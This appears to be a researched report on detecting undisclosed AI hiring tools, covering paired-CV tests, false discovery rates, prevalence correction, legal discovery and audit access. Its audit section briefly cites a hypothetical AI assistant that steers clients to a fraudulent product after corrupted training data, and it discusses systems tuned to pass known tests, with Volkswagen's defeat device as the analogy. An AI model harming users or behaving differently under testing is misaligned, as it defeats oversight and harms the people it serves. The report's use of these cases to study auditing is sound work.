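Establishing a low false positive rate also requires a large reference sample. If a regulator tests 20 employers known not to use AI and flags none, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The regulator would have to test 59 such employers without flagging any to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent.

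### How three economists judged 108 employers

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, the large hiring study by Kline, Rose and Walters mentioned earlier, shows how researchers can judge individual companies while limiting false accusations. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, at each of 108 companies and aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Employers contacted the Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often.

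For each company, the economists calculated the gap in contact rates at each job and tested whether the average gap was above zero. Each job supplied one figure, so several applications to the same manager did not count as separate evidence. Thirty-one companies had a p-value below 5 percent. If no company discriminated, about five would be expected to do so by chance.

The economists then limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accused companies that are innocent. The false positive rate, by contrast, is the share of innocent companies that the test accuses. They first estimated how many companies treated both groups alike. The p-values of such companies should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 45 percent should be above 0.55. The paper's estimate implies that 19 companies had p-values that high. Dividing 19 by 0.45 gives about 42 innocent companies, or 39 percent of the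 108. This estimate is probably too high, since some companies that discriminate will also have large p-values by chance.

Next, they looked for the highest p-value cut-off that kept the false discovery rate under 5 percent. Twenty-three companies had p-values of 0.0257 or less. The 42 innocent companies should produce about 42 × 0.0257, or 1.08, p-values that low. Dividing 1.08 by 23 gives a false discovery rate of 4.7 percent. A cut-off of 0.05 would expand the list to 31 companies, about two of them expected to be innocent, and raise the rate to 6.8 percent.

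The economists therefore concluded that 23 companies probably discriminated against Black applicants, and that about one of these 23 findings was likely to be wrong. They estimated that these companies accounted for nearly 40 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination in the experiment. They did not name the companies in the paper.

The length of the list depends on the method. It had 20 companies when the economists used a very cautious estimate of how many were innocent, and 35 when they calculated the p-values by reshuffling the names within pairs. When they allowed for discrimination in either direction instead of only against Black applicants, they identified only eight with their main method. An AI investigator who can't predict which version of a CV the software will favour would similarly identify fewer companies.

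A false discovery rate of 5 percent applies to the list as a whole. The company with the weakest evidence against it is more likely to be innocent than the one with the strongest, so an investigator who wants to accuse one company should calculate the probability that that particular company is innocent.

Even this experiment did not test for AI. Kline and colleagues found that the racial gaps varied little between companies whose hiring websites ran on different outside suppliers' software. They concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

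### Estimating how many operators use AI

A regulator may be able to estimate how common AI use is even when the evidence is too weak to accuse any particular operator. Suppose the regulator tests a random sample of 400 employers and flags 104, or 26 percent. Some of the 104 are false positives, and the test has also missed some employers that use AI. If the regulator knows the test's error rates, it can correct for both.

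The share flagged, F, consists of AI users that the test catches and other employers that it wrongly flags:

F = Sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving this for π gives the formula that *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives:

π = (F − f) / (S − f)

With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, the result is 0.21/0.75, or 28 percent. About 112 of the 400 employers use AI. The test catches about 90 of them and wrongly flags about 14 others, but the regulator cannot tell which of the flagged employers use AI. Sampling error adds a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, even if the error rates are exactly right.

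Epidemiologists routinely make this correction. *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* gives an example from Poland, where 16.5 percent of tests for a parasite were positive but the corrected estimate was 18.6 percent.

The estimate can also serve as the missing base rate. If 28 percent of employers use AI, the probability that a flagged employer uses it is 86 percent. Kline and Walters recommend this approach of using an experiment's results across all jobs to interpret the results for each one.

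But the correction can be badly wrong if the error rates are wrong. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the particular application. The table shows what a 26 percent flag rate would mean under other error rates.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Estimated share using AI |
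|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 5 percent | 28 percent |
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 23 percent |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent | 47 percent |

The error in the last row is a realistic danger if the regulator measured sensitivity only on employers that disclose their AI, since employers that don't disclose it may use different software. The regulator would then report 28 percent when the true figure was 47 percent.

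The estimate is least reliable when few employers use AI. If the regulator flags 8 percent of employers and believes the false positive rate is 5 percent, the formula gives a base rate of 4 percent, but if the false positive rate is really 8 percent, the correct base rate is zero. When the regulator flags a smaller share than the false positive rate, the formula gives an impossible negative number. If the test flags AI users and other employers equally often, S − f is zero and the results contain no information about how many employers use AI.

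With reliable error rates, the regulator could come closer to estimating the compliance rate that Wright's team could not calculate from New York's published notices. If 28 percent of employers used AI to screen applicants and 5 percent had posted a notice, at least 23 percent would be using it without posting one. For the reasons Wright's team gave, not all of these employers would be breaking the law.

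## From a positive test to a finding against the operator

If the New York retailer favours the rewritten CV in 15 of 18 discordant pairs, and the recruiters in the reference sample show no such preference, a language model is probably reading the applications. But the retailer may not owe anyone a notice. The test does not show that the software meets the legal definition or that its output influenced the decision enough to require one. It also does not show who supplied the software, although the city asks complainants to name the tool.

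### A recruiter who sees a score before deciding

Suppose the software scores each applicant out of 10, and a recruiter sees the score beside the CV before choosing whom to invite. The rewritten CVs score higher and get more invitations. The recruiter may be following the score without reading the CVs, or may be reading every CV and using the score only to choose between close candidates. New York's rule would cover the first case but probably not the second.

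Sending more pairs is not a practical way to tell whether the law applies. The employer described earlier combines a software score with marks from two recruiters. The law applies if the score counts for 40 percent of the total, but not if all three count equally and the score never overrules the recruiters. If rewriting a CV raises the software's score by one point, it raises the applicant's total by 0.40 points at the higher weight and 0.33 at the lower. If the test applicants' totals are spread evenly over 2.5 points around the cut-off, the rewrite would change the outcome in 16 percent of pairs at the higher weight and 13.3 percent at the lower. An investigator would need about 1,300 pairs to distinguish these rates reliably, and would also have to know the range of totals, which only the employer's records show.

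Ranked lists create a further difficulty. If a recruiter reads down the list and stops after finding ten good candidates, a person has chosen everyone who gets an interview, but the ranking alone has eliminated the applicants whose CVs the recruiter never reached.

The software might also produce no score. New York's rule doesn't cover a model that only copies skills from CVs into a form, but such a model may still extract more skills from a rewritten CV and so make it look better to the recruiter.

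The supplier is no easier to identify from outside. According to Workday's filing, as reported by Bot Mutiny, the features at issue in the Workday lawsuit came from two companies that trained them on different data, and each employer decided which to switch on. In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) reports that applicants may sue Workday as the employers' agent over what its own AI does, but not over screening criteria that an employer chose. The rejection email is the same in both cases, so an applicant cannot tell from it who is responsible.

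### The follow-up, step by step

The investigator should begin with the steps the operator is least likely to notice, because an operator that learns of the investigation may change its settings.

| Step | Does it need legal power? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the test record | No | What the testers sent and received, and when |
| Repeat the test with new testers | No | Whether the result holds up |
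| Check public traces | No | Which products the operator may use |
| Demand records | Yes, unless the operator cooperates | Whether the tool was on, what it produced and how staff used it |
| Interview staff | Only if they refuse | How far recruiters rely on the output |
| Ask for a demonstration | Only if the operator refuses | What recruiters see on their screens |

The record should include the CVs exactly as sent, the replies with their headers, saved copies of the web pages and the plan written before the test. For each file, the investigator can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and keep a log of who has handled it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) also advise outside investigators to save any version information the service reports.

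New testers should then repeat the test with newly written CVs and add a second kind of evidence, such as reply times. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend asking the provider for information early, before the model changes. But that request would alert the operator and could spoil the second test. A reasonable compromise is to finish the second test within a few weeks and then immediately ask the operator in writing to keep its records. In the United States, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a clear letter makes it hard for the company to deny that it expected one.

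Public traces can help identify the supplier. Software companies publish customer lists and case studies, and employers sometimes name a tool in their privacy notices or in job advertisements for staff to run it. The code of an application page, which any browser can display, may load files from a supplier's web address. These traces don't show that the employer switched on a particular feature, and a customer list may be years old, but they can make a legal complaint more specific. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Mahon Scoles, 2026) describes suits against a credit union and a tenant-screening company in which the plaintiffs had apparently used public information to work out which variables the algorithms considered.

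Real applicants can also ask for their own data where the law gives them that right. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) notes that weak enforcement makes that data hard to get even under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

### What to ask for, and from whom

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigators by what they can access. White-box investigators have the model's internal workings and training data, grey-box investigators have the logs and settings of the service that uses the model, and black-box investigators have neither. In their hypothetical example, an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces the behaviour to corrupted training data with high confidence. The firm can reconstruct what happened from its prompts and logs with medium confidence. An outside regulator can show that the assistant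 behaved harmfully, but can say why only with low confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their procedure as a starting point that nobody has yet evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

In a hiring case, the employer usually has the most useful records, because the settings and the applicants' files are in its account. The supplier may not be able to provide them. Strydom reports that the judge in the Workday case refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belongs to the employers and is stored in password-protected accounts that Workday is not free to open.

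The investigator can keep the request narrow by giving the date and application number of each test CV. The employer should be able to say what score or grade each one received, which settings applied that day and when anyone opened the file. Records of real applicants can show how much the software's output affected decisions. Suppose the software graded 900 applicants "low" and recruiters opened only 40 of their CVs. Unless another filter had already excluded the other 860, the software alone rejected them. Such records are far better evidence that the employer relied solely on the software than more matched pairs would be.

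Such logs may not exist, or the employer may have deleted them. The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs. The United States has no such general rule.

The investigator should read the records before holding interviews, so that they can compare what people say with what they did. Asking recruiters when they last invited someone with a low score is useful. Interviewing them separately from their managers also helps, because managers may know the written policy better than the daily practice.

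A demonstration can show whether the score appears before the CV, or whether the system hides low-scoring applicants unless the recruiter clicks to see them. The New York State Comptroller's auditors also recommended a demonstration. The recruiter should process some of the test CVs in the employer's own account, because a salesperson's demonstration with the default settings would show only what the product can do.

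### How courts treat requests about algorithms

*Discovery* is the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Companies often argue that their algorithms are trade secrets, but judges usually require them to hand over the material under a protective order, which limits who may see it, sometimes to the other side's lawyers alone.

Mahon Scoles searched for federal rulings since 2015 on requests for information about AI or algorithms. As of September 2025, judges had granted 35 of these requests in whole or in part and refused 18. They refused 11, including one in the CoreLogic tenant-screening case, because the requesting party had not shown that the information was relevant, and only three because the request was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

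These numbers do not measure how likely a job applicant's request is to succeed. They cover only disputes that produced a written ruling, and many of those were between companies over patents or trade secrets.

Mahon Scoles also found that judges are less willing to allow such requests when people make the final decision. This is a problem in the recruiter's case, where the plaintiff needs the records to show that the recruiter merely follows the score, but the employer argues that they are irrelevant because the recruiter decides. A good paired test helps the plaintiff because it suggests that the software's preferences affect who gets invited. The plaintiff can also start with written questions and sworn interviews, and ask for the algorithm itself only if the answers show why it matters. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a class action over parole decisions, the plaintiffs already knew that a risk-scoring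 tool considered age. They argued that their expert needed more data to see whether it gave age the wrong weight, and the judge agreed.

A tester who lacks standing to sue cannot use discovery. Even a genuine applicant must first persuade a judge that the claim is plausible, and Mahon Scoles considers this a greater obstacle than secrecy. A government agency with the power to demand documents can avoid both problems. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may investigate on suspicion alone that someone is breaking the law, or just to make sure that nobody is.

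### What examiners can see inside a bank

US banks have used algorithms to make lending decisions for decades, and federal examiners regularly inspect how they do it. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about the results. Financial regulators can send examiners to a lender's offices even without suspecting discrimination, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission relies almost entirely on complaints.

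All the interviewees who worked at institutions covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for complying with it. Some institutions rated each model by how directly it affected customers and tested the riskiest ones most thoroughly. Some sorted the variables a model might use into green, yellow and red lists, and forbade the red ones. If a model produced unequal results and the lender still wanted to use it, staff might write a memo for the regulator listing the model's variables, performance and test results, and explaining why the lender had rejected any fairer alternative.

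An examiner can use these documents to answer much of what a positive test leaves open, including what a model does, where the lender uses it and which alternatives the lender considered. They can also find a model even if it has never changed a tester's result. Black and colleagues did not, however, compare examiners with outside testers.

The prospect of inspection also seems to change behaviour. One bank lawyer said that the search for fairer models had more to do with avoiding "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than with the risk of being sued.

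But the system has serious weaknesses. Executives could overrule the fair lending team, and some firms cared more about satisfying the regulator with paperwork than about reducing unequal results. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well they work. They also depend on who runs the agency, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's change of priorities in 2025 showed. An examiner who relies on a lender's list of models could miss a model the lender left out, which an outside test might detect.

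### Why a negative test proves little

A test can find nothing even though the operator uses AI every day. A person may approve each decision and send the reply, which makes the timing look human and the software's preferences harder to see. The operator may hold all replies until the end of the week. Staff may handle applications differently if they suspect a test. Some systems, such as software that ranks existing employees for promotion, produce nothing that an outsider sees.

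Asking the operator to explain a decision doesn't solve the problem. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proved that no single explanation from a remote system can show that it isn't hiding its real reason. The paper compares the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

For example, suppose hiring software rejects a 58-year-old with two years of experience because of her age. The employer tells her that it rejects anyone with less than three years of experience, which fits everything she knows. An employer can always find such an explanation, because exactly half of all possible accept-or-reject rules that ignore age would reject her.

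She could expose the lie by finding a 30-year-old with the same experience who got an interview. Le Merrer and Trédan use the term *incoherent pair* for two people who match on every feature the operator admits to using but get different answers. They proved that a system has at least one such pair if it uses a hidden feature and none if it doesn't. Finding a pair therefore proves that the system uses a hidden feature, but an investigator who finds none would have to try every possible input to rule that out.

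That proof assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Talenteria's platform scored identical CVs differently, so an incoherent pair there could arise by chance. An investigator would need duplicate tests to rule this out.

Le Merrer and Trédan also measured how hard such pairs are to find. They trained 30 small neural networks on 1,000 German credit records and treated employment, age, foreign status and a combined field for sex and marital status as the hidden features. Swapping all four with those of another customer changed the credit decision only 4.25 percent of the time. They estimated that a user would need 160 pairs to be 99 percent confident of detecting the hidden features, and 2,555 pairs if only sex and marital status varied. If each pair independently had a 4.25 percent chance of changing the decision, 107 would be enough, but most employers would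 notice even that many. At the same rate, the 20 pairs planned for the New York retailer would show no change 42 percent of the time.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that passed its official tests while hiding its normal behaviour. Their software recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that, on ordinary roads, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator retested some and found that their emissions were still too high. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed the software.

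The laboratory tests had failed because the company knew exactly what they involved. Covert testers have an advantage because they resemble ordinary customers, as the road tests resembled ordinary driving. But the road measurements did not establish why emissions were so high, and regulators learned why only because they could keep the cars off the market.

### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside access is too weak for a serious audit. Auditors miss rare failures because an AI system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and they cannot examine the system's parts separately. A system may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and developers who know the test can correct its answers without removing the cause of the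 bias.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access and *outside-the-box* access, which covers documents, training data and details of how an organisation uses the system. They answer concerns about leaks by pointing out that financial auditors work under strict confidentiality rules and that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to examine nuclear facilities on site.

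Cen and Alur want every auditor to have at least black-box access, though they accept that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions. They think code and training data are often less conclusive than they seem, because the same data and methods can produce models that behave differently, and only the finished model shows what people encounter. They also think auditors often don't need full access to how a developer built a system, since a procedure tailored to each system would be hard to use widely.

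Outside tests are practical for detecting undisclosed AI because they need no cooperation from the operator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access to the most advanced systems still depends on the developer's discretion, and an operator that hides its AI is unlikely to offer it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that growing secrecy among AI companies makes black-box methods more desirable.

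A covert tester has even less than black-box access, because the replies come from an organisation in which people and software may both play a part. Casper and colleagues' objection that auditors cannot separate the components is therefore even stronger here. But the model's internal numbers would not settle whether New York's law applies, because they don't show whether a recruiter read the CV. The employer's settings and logs are more useful for establishing that than the model itself.

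### Choosing whom to inspect

An inspection needs less evidence than a fine, so even a test too weak to prove a violation can help a regulator decide whom to inspect. In the earlier example, 20 of the 400 employers used AI, and the test flagged 35 employers, only 16 of which were AI users. Fining all 35 would be unjust, but inspecting them would find those 16, while inspecting 35 employers at random would find about two AI users.

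The other 19 would face an inspection although they had done nothing wrong. The regulator can limit the burden by first sending a short written question and checking the recruitment system's settings, and by naming no employer until it has confirmed a violation. An employer that can show the relevant features were off should face no further questions unless other evidence emerges.

The regulator should also inspect some employers that passed the test, as bank examiners visit lenders they do not suspect. Suppose 300 employers pass. If inspectors visit 50 of them at random and find undisclosed AI at five, the test has probably missed about 30 employers that use it. The regulator needs this figure to estimate how common undisclosed AI is, and few outside investigators could obtain it on their own.
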